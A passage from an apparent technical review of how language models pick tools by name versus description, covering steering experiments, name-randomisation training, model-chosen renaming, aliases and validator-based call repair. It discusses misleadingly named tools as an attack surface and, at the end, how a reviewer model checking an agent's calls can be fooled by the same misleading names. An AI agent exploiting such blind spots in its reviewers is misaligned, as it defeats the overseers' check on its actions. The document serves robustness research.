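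The choice may still depend on names. The tool lists in this experiment contained only names and parameters, without descriptions. A hidden state in the middle of the network could still reflect the meaning of the word "weather" in `get_weather`.

### Steering with anonymous and shuffled names

Wu and colleagues also steered models whose tool lists included descriptions. With readable names, seven models switched tools in 187 to 209 of the 210 pairs. When the tools were called `tool_00` to `tool_14`, none of the seven switched in more than 2.

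Steering in the last layer can't work with these labels because it changes only the first token of the answer, and all 15 labels begin with the same token. The model writes `tool_` whatever the target is, then completes the number from a prompt that still contains the original request. This result therefore doesn't show that steering, or the choice itself, depends on meaningful names. Without steering, the models could choose well with these labels.

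The original list of readable names has a milder form of this problem. Four of its names begin with "get", and a weather request that starts with "get" always ends as `get_weather`. That puts a limit on the number of possible switches:

- The other 11 tools have distinct first tokens, and each can be a target for requests from 14 tools, which makes 154 pairs.
- A request for any of those 11 tools can also reach one of the four "get" tools, whichever the model writes after "get". That adds at most 11 pairs.

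The total is 165 out of 210, and the three best models reached 161 to 163. The results of 187 to 209 with readable names exceed this limit, so those names must have had more distinct beginnings. A fair test of anonymous names would also need distinct beginnings, for example labels that each start with a different letter.

Shuffling the readable names across the tools gives a more useful result. If the weather tool is now named `send_email`, steering towards it could make the model write `send_email`, the name printed in the list, or `get_weather`, the name a reader would expect. On five of the seven models, steering produced the printed name.

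This suggests that five of the seven models had connected a request about the weather with the tool that reports the weather, and treated the tool's name as a label. If they had matched requests to names, their hidden states would have been leading towards the output `get_weather`, and steering would have pushed the models towards that name. The other two models didn't show this pattern. But the 15 tools were easy to tell apart, and the count doesn't show how often each model followed the printed name.

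A separate test also found information about tools that didn't depend on their labels. Wu and colleagues replayed airline customer-service conversations with the tools named `act_A` to `act_N`, then again with the labels assigned to different tools. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the upcoming tool from the hidden states in one version. It did about as well on the other version, with an average difference of at most 4 points for each of the five models. But both versions used the same conversations, so the classifier may partly have recognised what the customer was asking for.

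### From an encoder to models that write calls

Laya and generative models are both built from layers of attention, and the last token of the prompt has a role similar to that of Laya's markers. Wu and colleagues ran pairs of requests for different tools and copied the output of one layer's attention at that token from one run to the other. This closed 44% of the gap between the two tools' scores at layer 23 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, and 41% at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen 3 4B. Information about the tool therefore reaches the last token about two thirds of the way through the model, a little later than names reach the markers in Laya. The experiment changed only the request, so it doesn't separate the information that came from names from the information that came from descriptions.

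The two kinds of model have to match names to requests somewhat differently. In Laya, information flows between tokens in both directions, so the representation of "billing" can reflect the customer's message whether the message comes before or after it. A typical generative model processes text from left to right, and the tool list usually comes before the request. In that order, information from the question can't reach the tokens of `get_weather`, so the matching has to happen at the request or at the end of the prompt.

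The strength of the effect also varies so much across three similar models that Laya's 52.7% can't be used to estimate how often a large model would follow a swapped tool name. Sun and colleagues tested a third typed decision model, Open-Jev, which changed only 19.5% of its choices when "yes" and "no" were exchanged, a quarter of Laya's rate. They suggest that a one-word name counts for less in Open-Jev because the model averages over all the words of an option. Open-Jev was also much less accurate to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

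The more general finding, that a model can work from descriptions alone but still follow a name when the two disagree, is more likely to hold elsewhere. The code experiments found much the same in generative models, which could interpret programs with placeholder names but were misled by false ones. It is much less certain that generative models process names through a few identifiable connections.

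A direct test would give a generative model swapped tool names and block its attention first to the names, then to the descriptions. This is harder than in Laya because the model also has to read a name to copy it into the call. Researchers would have to block the names while the model chooses a tool and restore them before it writes the call, but the steering results suggest that these two stages overlap.

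## Training models to depend less on names

Ordinary training does little to make a model rely on descriptions over names, because the two nearly always agree. Researchers can change that by renaming the tools in some training examples and keeping the descriptions the same. The correct tool doesn't change, so a model that relies on names makes mistakes that training can correct. Four research groups have used versions of this method, called name randomisation. Their results depend a good deal on whether the new names are meaningless or misleading.

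### Training on RoTBench's own noise

In 2024, Ye and colleagues followed their RoTBench experiments with a training method called RoTTuning. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes new user requests. Each prompt gives it some tools, three existing requests and two that it wrote earlier, and asks for seven more. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 4,077 requests.
2. GPT-4 carries out each request with undamaged tool names, in up to nine turns. Each turn becomes one training example, which makes 12,247.
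3. The researchers add RoTBench's noise to copies of these examples: 3,000 each for the Slight, Medium and Heavy levels and 1,500 for Union. The total is now 22,747.
4. They train LLaMA-2-7B on all the examples five times over. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The table compares the resulting model, RoTLLaMA, with GPT-4 on RoTBench, in per cent:

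| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTLLaMA, right tool | 76.19 | 72.38 | 70.48 | 65.24 | 63.81 |
| GPT-4, right tool | 80.00 | 77.14 | 84.29 | 60.00 | 58.10 |
| RoTLLaMA, whole call right | 42.86 | 36.19 | 34.29 | 28.10 | 28.57 |
| GPT-4, whole call right | 40.00 | 35.71 | 46.19 | 25.24 | 30.48 |

RoTLLaMA's accuracy in selecting tools varied by 12.38 points across the levels. GPT-4's varied by 26.19 points, with its best score at Medium. Ye and colleagues give 21.90 points for GPT-4 because they measured from its Clean score. RoTLLaMA chose the right tool more often than GPT-4 only at Heavy and Union, the levels with swapped names. The earlier estimation method puts accuracy on swapped names alone at about 54% for RoTLLaMA and about 40% for GPT-4.

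These scores probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote the training requests from RoTBench's own 105 test requests, and the noise followed the same rules as in the test. RoTLLaMA may therefore have learned what many of the benchmark's tools do, which would help it choose the right tool even when the name is wrong.

Training without the noisy copies is a fairer comparison because the requests stay the same. The average score then fell noticeably and the scores varied more between levels, so the noise did help. But the paper's headline gain of 16.10 points is larger than the effect of the noise alone, because it is the difference between RoTLLaMA and a version that had neither the noisy copies nor LoRA.

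### Random strings in place of names

Hammer's training method, also from 2024, replaces names with random strings, which Lin and colleagues call function masking. Suppose a training example contains the weather tool, and its `units` parameter has a default value:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Reports present temperature and sky conditions for one place.",
  "parameters": {
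    "location": {"description": "Town and country, such as Lima, Peru"},
    "units": {"description": "Scale for the temperature", "default": "celsius"}
  }
}
```

For the Oslo question, the correct answer is a call to `get_weather` with `location` set to "Oslo, Norway" and `units` set to "celsius". Masking changes the example in four steps:

1. A random string replaces the tool's name.
2. Other random strings replace the parameter names.
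3. A random value replaces each default and moves into the parameter's description.
4. The same new names go into the correct answer.

The tool might then look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Rk7vQe2L",
  "description": "Reports present temperature and sky conditions for one place.",
  "parameters": {
    "pX93b": {"description": "Town and country, such as Lima, Peru"},
    "mT4dWz": {"description": "Scale for the temperature. Default: fahrenheit"}
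  }
}
```

The correct answer is now this call:

```json
{
  "name": "Rk7vQe2L",
  "arguments": {"pX93b": "Oslo, Norway", "mT4dWz": "celsius"}
}
```

The third step is riskier than the others. If the original answer left out `units` because Celsius was the default, leaving it out of the masked answer would result in Fahrenheit. Changing names would not fix this, but Lin and colleagues describe updating only the names in the answer.

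In the paper's masked example, a user asks about the current weather in Sydney. Three of the four tools deal with weather, and the fourth forecasts air quality. The correct tool, `WoDdNSe7e7K5`, fetches weather updates for a city, while the other two weather tools give hourly forecasts. Choosing correctly takes more than recognising the topic, so the example gives a model practice in comparing descriptions closely.

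Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples. They added 7,500 examples in which no tool fit and the correct answer was an empty list, because training on tool calls had made the models worse at recognising such cases.

The method was also applied to DeepSeek-Coder to check that it worked on other models. This allows a comparison with xLAM-7B-fc, which started from the same family of models and was also trained on the 60,000 examples. The table gives F1 scores for complete calls.

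| Benchmark | xLAM-7B-fc | DeepSeek-Coder 7B with Hammer's training |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 80.69 | 75.18 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 64.24 | 60.04 |
| ToolAlpaca | 58.96 | 62.95 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.87 | 93.20 |
| Nexus Raven | 57.50 | 83.35 |
| Average | 67.65 | 74.94 |

The Hammer version did much better than the other model on Seal-Tools and Nexus Raven and somewhat worse on API-Bank. But it also trained on the 7,500 extra examples, so masking isn't the only difference between the two models.

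Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of masking better in a smaller experiment. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on Seal-Tools several times, masking a different share of the examples each time. Masking a large share slowed the model's learning on Seal-Tools but improved its results on API-Bank, which it hadn't trained on. Names are apparently a less useful shortcut when the naming style changes. The API-Bank gain also makes it less likely that masking caused the 7B model's losses on that benchmark.

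### Reinforcement learning on altered tool lists

Zhou and colleagues borrowed the idea for ToolRL-DR from robotics. Engineers often train a robot in many varied simulations, so that real conditions are less likely to be unlike anything in its training. ToolRL-DR varies the requests and tool lists instead:

1. It starts from Qwen2.5-3B and ToolRL, an existing recipe with about 4,000 unaltered examples.
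2. It replaces these with 3,905 altered ones, spread evenly over 16 types of change. Four types are typos or paraphrases, six add duplicate or similar tools, and six use misleading metadata, the group that caused the largest drops in AgentRobustBench.
3. The model writes four answers to each example. A scoring program gives each answer up to 1 point for its format and up to 3 for the right tool name and parameters.
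4. Training makes answers that beat the average of their group more likely, and the others less likely.

The last step uses a method called GRPO. If *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the four scores) / (standard deviation of the four scores).

A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer and a negative one lowers it. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them about which tool to choose. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes picking the right tool by chance or by reading its description.

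The next table compares the released ToolRL model, trained on unaltered examples, with ToolRL-DR. Accuracy is in per cent and the gain is in percentage points.

| Test cases | Unaltered training | Altered training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.8 | 64.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost, telling suffix | 19.6 | 46.1 | 26.5 |
| Speed, telling suffix | 19.6 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| Cost, neutral suffix | 39.2 | 45.1 | 5.9 |
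| Speed, neutral suffix | 31.4 | 46.1 | 14.7 |
| Cost, abbreviated name | 6.9 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| Speed, abbreviated name | 6.2 | 13.9 | 7.7 |

Across all six types of misleading metadata, the accuracy drop shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points, with no significant change in clean accuracy. The model improved most when the wrong tool had a telling suffix such as `_Budget`. In the cost cases, it had done about 20 points worse with a telling suffix than with a neutral one, and the new training removed that difference.

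The model could have learned just to avoid suffixes rather than to read about costs, because the training examples with suffixes probably follow the same pattern as the test cases, where the plain name is always right. That habit wouldn't help with abbreviated names, where the gains were small, though the doubtful answer key for those cases would also have lowered the scores.

To measure the effect of training on misleading metadata, Zhou and colleagues trained two more models on equal amounts of altered data. The alterations were only typos, paraphrases and extra tools for one model, and these plus misleading metadata for the other.

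| Training examples | Accuracy with misleading metadata (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18.8 | 45.0 |
| Typos, paraphrases and extra tools | 23.0 | 38.8 |
| The same, plus misleading metadata | 30.3 | 34.5 |

When training left out misleading metadata, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, a little over a third of the 11.5-point gain with it. The improvement looks larger when measured by the drop from clean-task accuracy, which shrank by 6.2 points out of a possible 10.5. But about 2 of those 6.2 points come from this model's lower accuracy on the clean tasks, 61.8% instead of 63.8%.

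The extra tools may explain why the first model improved at all. Many of those examples contain two tools with the same name, so the model has to tell them apart by their descriptions or parameters.

Reinforcement learning on unaltered examples barely changed the drop, which was 44.6 points for the original Qwen2.5-3B and 45.0 after ToolRL. After ordinary supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate correct answers, the drop was 44.3. The altered examples therefore seem to matter more than the training method, although Zhou and colleagues don't report a supervised model trained on altered examples.

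### Meaningless names teach something different

Khan and colleagues directly compared different kinds of renaming in Laya, the small model that chooses among named options and writes no text. They started with the same 2,818 examples as in the further training described earlier. They added 761 copies in which they either replaced the option names with neutral ones (letters, numbers or random three-letter strings) or moved each name to another option's description. Of two other versions, one used only the neutral names and the other used only the moved names.

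In the test with swapped names, each option has a name that belongs to another. All figures are percentages of 951 questions.

| Renamed copies in training | Original names: correct | No descriptions: correct | Swapped names: picks by description | Swapped names: picks by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 83.8 | 33.1 | 58.8 |
| Neutral names only | 85.7 | 83.9 | 41.0 | 51.6 |
| Moved names only | 88.0 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 6.8 |
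| Both | 87.5 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 10.9 |

Training on renamed copies with neutral tool names barely reduced name-following. The model's name-following rate was 51.6%, within the range of 47.8% to 58.8% from four training runs without any renamed copies. Training on copies that moved real names to the wrong descriptions almost eliminated name-following.

The training moved names only by shifting the whole set along the list, so a model might have learned that pattern instead of learning to follow descriptions. Khan and colleagues tested this by rearranging the names in other ways. The model trained on moved names followed the name in only 1.0% of these cases, so it hadn't just learned the pattern.

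A simplified model shows why the two kinds of renaming have such different effects. Suppose an option scores *a* points if its name fits and *b* points if its description fits. With *K* options, the probability of choosing the right one is then

original names: e^(*a*+*b*) / (e^(*a*+*b*) + *K* − 1)

neutral names: e^*b* / (e^*b* + *K* − 1)

moved names: e^*b* / (e^*b* + e^*a* + *K* − 2)

Training adjusts *a* and *b* to raise these probabilities. With the original names, increasing either one helps. With neutral names, *a* is not in the formula, so training can raise *b* but does not lower *a*. With moved names, a high *a* makes the wrong option more likely, so training lowers it. When the name and description disagree, the model follows the description only if *b* is greater than *a*, and only the examples with moved names directly train *b* to exceed *a*.

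Laya also had little to learn from neutral names, because it could already work from the descriptions when letters replaced the names.

Hammer's random strings are neutral names in this sense. By analogy, its training should help with opaque names like `func_12` but may do much less when a tool has a misleading name. Many of the problems Lin and colleagues wanted to solve involve misleading names, such as a model choosing `fetch_data` because a tool with that name did something else in training. They tested their models with random names but not with swapped ones.

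ToolRL provides some indirect evidence because part of its training data comes from Hammer. If that part includes masked examples, the released ToolRL model was trained on random names, yet it still chose tools with misleading suffixes very often.

The analogy with Laya has limits. The small xLAM model that Lin and colleagues tested did much worse with random names, so such a model has more to learn from masking than Laya did, including how to copy a random string. The share of masked examples could matter too. Laya's renamed copies were added to the original examples, so the model was still rewarded for reading names. If masking replaced most of the originals, *b* could rise while *a* stayed about the same, and the description might eventually outweigh the name. Training the same generative model once on random strings and once on moved names would settle the question.

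### Names the model hasn't seen in training

Name randomisation worked less well on unfamiliar sets of options. Khan and colleagues trained another pair of models without the questions about hardware failures and sentiments, then tested both on all four sets of options. These are the name-following rates, in per cent:

| | Sets used in training | Unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| Without renamed copies | 53.7 | 68.2 |
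| With renamed copies | 9.2 | 27.3 |

Renaming removed 83% of the name-following on familiar sets but only 60% on unseen ones, partly because models are especially likely to follow sentiment names such as "positive". On a smaller sample of 160 questions from these two sets, a name-randomised model that had trained on them followed the name 14.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% for one that hadn't. The model's learned preference for descriptions carried over to new names, but part of what it learned was specific to the names in training.

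Unseen sets of options are the more realistic test for function calling, because applications keep adding tools that the model was not trained on. Laya's training data covered at most four sets of options, so training on a wider variety might generalize better to unseen ones. Hammer and ToolRL-DR were both trained on much more varied tools, but neither paper reports a name-following rate for unfamiliar tools.

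The name-randomised version of Laya also continued to use names. When Khan and colleagues blocked four of its middle layers from accessing the descriptions, its name-following rate rose from 11.2% to 55.9%. In the simplified model, *b* had become greater than *a*, but *a* hadn't fallen to zero.

### Do models lose a useful clue?

One objection to all these methods is that tool names are usually accurate, so a model that learned to ignore them would do worse whenever the description was vague or missing.

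Accuracy with ordinary names, by contrast, rose by 0.5 points with ToolRL-DR and by 1.1 points in Laya, or by 2.6 points in the pair trained on only two sets of options. The ToolRL-DR result is weak evidence because each score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so a moderate loss could go undetected. The Laya results are more precise, with margins of 2 or 3 points.

But these tests mostly include clear descriptions, so a model could stop using names altogether and still do well. Deleting the descriptions is a better check, because such a model would then do little better than guessing. Without descriptions, Laya's accuracy was 83.8% after training without renamed copies, 83.0% after training with all four kinds of renaming and 80.7% after training with moved names only. Repeated training runs gave 82.2% to 84.1% without renaming and 80.7% to 83.0% with all four kinds. Training on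 renamed copies therefore probably lowers accuracy by a point or two, and slightly more if every renamed copy has a misleading name.

Keeping some unaltered examples in the training data might further limit the loss of clean accuracy, since the model is still rewarded for using names in those examples. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a version of ToolRL-DR, leaving about half of its training examples unaltered. Its clean accuracy was 65.8% and its drop was 36.4 points, compared with 64.3% and 33.1 points for the version trained only on altered examples. The difference in clean accuracy is too small to show that the unaltered examples helped.

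A more serious problem occurs when the name is right and the description is wrong. The version of Laya trained on moved names followed the description in 87.2% of conflicts, because the description was always correct in its training. A tool-calling model that did the same would be more likely to call `search_onestop_flight` for a direct flight, following the tool's mistaken description in τ-bench instead of its accurate name.

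## Fixing the interface or repairing the call without retraining

Many developers can't retrain the model they use because it is closed or training costs too much. But they control the tool list given to the model and the software that receives its calls. They can give the tools better names, or check each call before running it and ask the model to correct mistakes.

### Letting the model choose the names

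In PA-Tool, the renaming method that Lee and colleagues propose, the model suggests what each tool should be called. The method has four steps, which it repeats for parameter names:

1. The model reads the tool's description and suggests a name 32 times, with some randomness so that the suggestions vary.
2. A program counts how many of the other suggestions have nearly the same spelling as each one.
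3. The suggestion with the most near neighbours becomes the tool's new name. In a tie, the program picks the one closest to the name that the model suggests without randomness.
4. The application stores the old and new names in a table. When the model calls the new name, the application looks up the old one and runs the original tool.

The program measures similarity by edit distance *d*, the smallest number of letters to add, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Two names are neighbours if their distance is at most a threshold *T*:

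*T* = 0.2 × length of the longest suggestion

score of *s*ᵢ = number of other suggestions *s*ⱼ with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ *T*

Suppose a model makes only five suggestions for the weather tool. The longest, `current_conditions`, has 18 characters, so *T* is 3.6.

| Suggestion | Neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | `fetch_weather`, `city_weather` | 2 |
| `fetch_weather` | `get_weather` | 1 |
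| `city_weather` | `get_weather` | 1 |
| `weather_report` | None | 0 |
| `current_conditions` | None | 0 |

Turning "get" into "fetch" takes three changes (replacing the g with an f, then adding a c and an h). Turning "get" into "city" also takes three, but turning "fetch" into "city" takes four, which is over the threshold. "Get" therefore has the most neighbours, and the new name is `get_weather`. With 32 suggestions, some will be identical, and each copy counts as a neighbour of the others.

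Lee and colleagues borrowed this score from a method for detecting whether a model has memorised test data. A model that has often seen a text in training tends to produce nearly the same output each time. To check that the score reflects familiarity, they trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool schemas, and the scores rose in all four. Renaming the tools took 8 to 16 seconds per benchmark on one graphics processor.

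### How much the new names help

The table shows the percentage of correct tool choices on RoTBench without noise and on the MetaTool task with similar tools. For MetaTool, two people with a software engineering background also wrote more intuitive tool names.

| Model | RoTBench, original | RoTBench, PA-Tool | MetaTool, original | MetaTool, human names | MetaTool, PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
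| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 18.1 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 55.2 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 69.3 | 70.4 |

All four models improved on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on RoTBench, 10.5 points, or 11 of the 105 requests. The human names worked better than PA-Tool's for the two Qwen models and worse for the two Llama models.

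Counting neighbours may not matter much. When Lee and colleagues used the most frequent suggestion instead, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on RoTBench, getting only two fewer requests right than with PA-Tool. With a single suggestion generated without randomness, it scored 63.8%.

Some of the original names were also poor. PA-Tool renamed MetaTool's `Figlet` to `ascii_converter` and `universal` to `web_analyzer`. Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names without knowing which was which. They found the new name easier to understand in 52% of comparisons and the original in 10%. Names chosen by one model also helped another. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.6% on MetaTool's similar tools with names from Qwen2.5-7B, almost as high as with its own. The benefit therefore probably comes more from clearer names, which a careful developer could also write, than from matching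 one model's habits.

Larger models gained less on average. On RoTBench, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 79.1% to 82.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.9% to 84.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% to 74.3%, a difference of one request. Lee and colleagues think larger models have less trouble with unfamiliar names. Results were more mixed on MetaTool requests that need several tools, where GPT-4.1-mini gained 12.1 points but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 5.7 and GPT-4.1-nano lost 4.4. New names can lose useful detail, as when `ProductComparison` became `compare_options`, so a developer should test them before using them.

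### Why a familiar name helps

PA-Tool derives each new name from the tool's description, so the name adds no information to it. A model that fully understood the descriptions and copied names perfectly would gain nothing from the new names. The gains must come from making the right tool easier to recognise, its name easier to write, or both.

Constrained decoding helps to separate these explanations because it guarantees a valid name and format. With the constraint, Llama 3.1 8B no longer gained from the new names on RoTBench, scoring 64.8% with the original names and 63.8% with the new ones. The two Qwen models also did slightly worse with the new names, and only Llama 3.2 3B still improved, from 62.9% to 68.6%. Much of the original gain on RoTBench therefore probably came from fewer invented names and unusable answers. On MetaTool's similar tools, the new names still added 0.2 to 4.1 points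 under the constraint, which suggests that they also made the right tool a little easier to choose.

Lee and colleagues also had each model rewrite the tool descriptions as one or two plain sentences while keeping the original names. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on RoTBench by 0.9 points, far less than renaming did. But on MetaTool requests that no candidate tool could handle, rewriting the descriptions raised its score from 53.5% to 76.9%, compared with 66.0% for renaming. A model may need more detail than a short name can give to recognize that no tool fits.

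Because PA-Tool replaces tool names, it also removes any typos, random strings or swaps in them, but it can't correct a wrong description. For example, it might use the mistaken description of τ-bench's `search_onestop_flight` to rename the tool `search_direct_flights`, and the model would lose the original name, its only correct clue.

### Neutral names and aliases

An application can also hide the original tool names from the model. Tajdini and colleagues' adapter replaces every tool name with a label such as `function_01` before the model reads the list, then restores the original name in the model's call. They tested it on a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with ToolRL's unaltered examples. The neutral names raised accuracy from 29.6% to 59.7% when the candidate list included a costlier or slower equivalent of the right tool, but lowered it from 73.3% to 70.7% on the unchanged BFCL tasks.

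Neutral names removed one misleading clue, but the gain depended on the order of the tools in the list. When the costlier or slower tool came first, the same model scored only 32.4% even with neutral names.

A developer who wants to keep the original names can put a readable alias beside each one. The model still calls each tool by its original name, so nothing needs translating. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, aliases raised the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini completed successfully from 21 to all 30. If aliases had no effect, nine changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

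Zheng and colleagues chose this remedy because most failures with altered interfaces came from picking the wrong tool. For 30 tasks with altered user requests, they instead told the model to reason step by step about the parameters, but it still completed only 21. Most failures with altered requests also began with the wrong tool, so more careful work on the parameters couldn't fix them.

The aliases were accurate because Zheng and colleagues had written the tools themselves. A developer can likewise write an accurate alias for an in-house tool with an opaque name. An alias for a tool on someone else's server would usually have to be based on the tool's description, so it would repeat any mistakes there.

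### Checking the call and trying again

SchemaShield-Lite, the repair method that Chattopadhyay and colleagues developed, leaves the names alone and checks what the model writes. Suppose the weather tool requires both `location` and `units`, but an outdated example in its description uses the field name `city`. The model copies the old name and forgets the units:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
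  "arguments": {"city": "Oslo, Norway"}
}
```

A program called a validator compares this call with the schema and lists the errors. Its report might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "get_weather",
  "unknown_fields": ["city"],
  "missing_fields": ["location", "units"]
}
```

The model then gets one chance to repair an invalid call. The new prompt contains the conversation, the faulty call, the error report and a short summary of the tool with its current field names. If the call has no usable tool name, the model first chooses again from the candidate list.

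Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on tools with outdated examples, renamed parameters and added distractors. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 DICE-BENCH tasks and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 BFCL tasks, without breaking any correct calls. The repaired DICE-BENCH score was higher than the model's score of roughly 76% with unchanged tools, because 10 of the 29 repaired tasks were ones it had also failed with the unchanged tools.

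To find out whether a second attempt alone would help as much, they compared the method with two simpler retries in separate runs. The figures are percentages of correct calls:

| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| Same prompt again | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Retry with an error notice and the tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3 | 79.5 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the detailed error report is why the repair step works better than repeating the prompt. The report probably matters a great deal, but repeating the prompt is a weak comparison. They ran the models without deliberate randomness, so the same prompt would usually produce much the same answer. The repair step also allowed longer answers than the first call. If the plain retry kept the shorter limit, part of the difference could come from calls that didn't fit within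 it. A retry with the longer limit but no error report would settle this.

Repairing calls used 32.6% more tokens on DICE-BENCH and 47.1% more on BFCL. The model attempted a repair on 16% of the DICE-BENCH tasks and 32% of the BFCL tasks. In a later BFCL run, each repair took 13 seconds on average, which added an average of about 3.5 seconds per task across all tasks. That delay may be acceptable for a booking agent but too long for a voice assistant.

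The benefit also depends on the model. On the altered BFCL tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama 4 Scout rose only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama often left out the tool name, and in 43 cases the retry still didn't identify a tool to repair. GPT-4o-mini made few errors before the repair and rose from 84.0% to 86.0%, which could be due to chance.

### What to put in an error report

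Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested which parts of an error report help a model most. They used 50 small text games in which the model planned a few commands, such as opening a chest and taking a spoon. If a command was impossible, the model received feedback and could try again, up to four attempts in all. The table shows the percentage of games won:

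| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A plain error message | 28 | 16 |
| Which command failed | 36 | 18 |
| Which command failed and up to 12 valid alternatives, in JSON | 72 | 58 |
| The same information in prose | 70 | 58 |

Most of the gain came from the alternatives, and their format hardly mattered. The alternatives in the games were valid replacements for the exact command that had failed, whereas a list of tool names doesn't help a model that has named the right tool but left out a field. This difference may explain why Qwen3.5-9B benefited little from such a list. By the same reasoning, a validator should list the available tools after an invented tool name, and the tool's parameters after an unknown field.

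### Valid calls to the wrong tool

The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) applies three typical rules: the tool name must exist, the parameters must match the schema and include all the required ones, and each value must have the right type. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) also checks values against a fixed list of options, which would reject "kelvin" for the weather tool's `units`. None of these rules checks whether the call does what the user asked.

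A call with a valid format can therefore still be incorrect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format by 15.5 points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. For the Oslo question, the next table shows which failures better names and a validator can address.

| Failure | Better names or aliases | Validator and retry |
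|---|---|---|
| Writes `get_forecast`, which isn't in the list | Make it less likely | Detects it |
| Leaves out `location` | Probably little effect | Detects it |
| Doesn't recognise `x7Kq2` as the weather tool and calls another | Make it less likely | Misses it if the arguments fit |
| Calls another tool because it is named `get_weather` | Make it less likely if the description is right | Misses it if the arguments fit |
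| Asks for Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | Probably little effect | Misses it |

SchemaShield-Lite did well partly because a validator can detect most of the failures in its tests. Qwen3.5-9B made an invalid or incomplete call in all 45 BFCL tasks that it passed before the changes but failed after them. When tasks that the model also failed before the changes are included, the validator detected 73 of 84 failures on BFCL and 63 of 85 on DICE-BENCH.

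It would probably detect a much smaller share in ToolRobustBench, where most failures with altered interfaces occur because the model chooses the wrong tool, and format errors are rare. Tajdini and colleagues found an even clearer case when they gave a trained Qwen3.5-4B model equivalent tools with different costs or speeds. When the model named the wrong tool, it chose the costlier or slower equivalent 98.9% of the time. Such a call is usually valid because the tool exists and takes the same arguments.

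If a misleadingly named tool takes different arguments from those its name suggests, the validator may reject the call, but the repair could make the error worse. Suppose a tool called `get_weather` actually sends emails and requires `to`, `subject` and `body`. A model that follows the name might fill in `location` and `units`, which the validator would reject. SchemaShield-Lite would then prompt the model to correct its call to the same tool, because a tool with that name exists. If the model invented a recipient and a message, the second call could pass the check and send an email. When most of the fields don't fit, it would be safer to let the model choose again from the whole list of tools.

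A second language model can check whether a call is both valid and sensible. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a reviewer model checks each call before it runs and gives feedback to the GPT-4o agent that wrote it. This improved results by 5.5% on BFCL requests that no tool could handle and by 7.1% on the longer conversations of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing calls before they run, also uses a language model to look for implausible arguments. Wrong tool choices were among the errors its feedback most often corrected in multi-step tasks.

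A model that reviews an agent's tool calls can be misled by the same names if it reads the same tool list. If a user asks about the weather and the agent calls `get_weather`, the reviewer may approve the call without noticing that the tool sends emails. Giving the reviewer the descriptions with neutral names would remove the misleading name, but the review would require another model call for every tool call.
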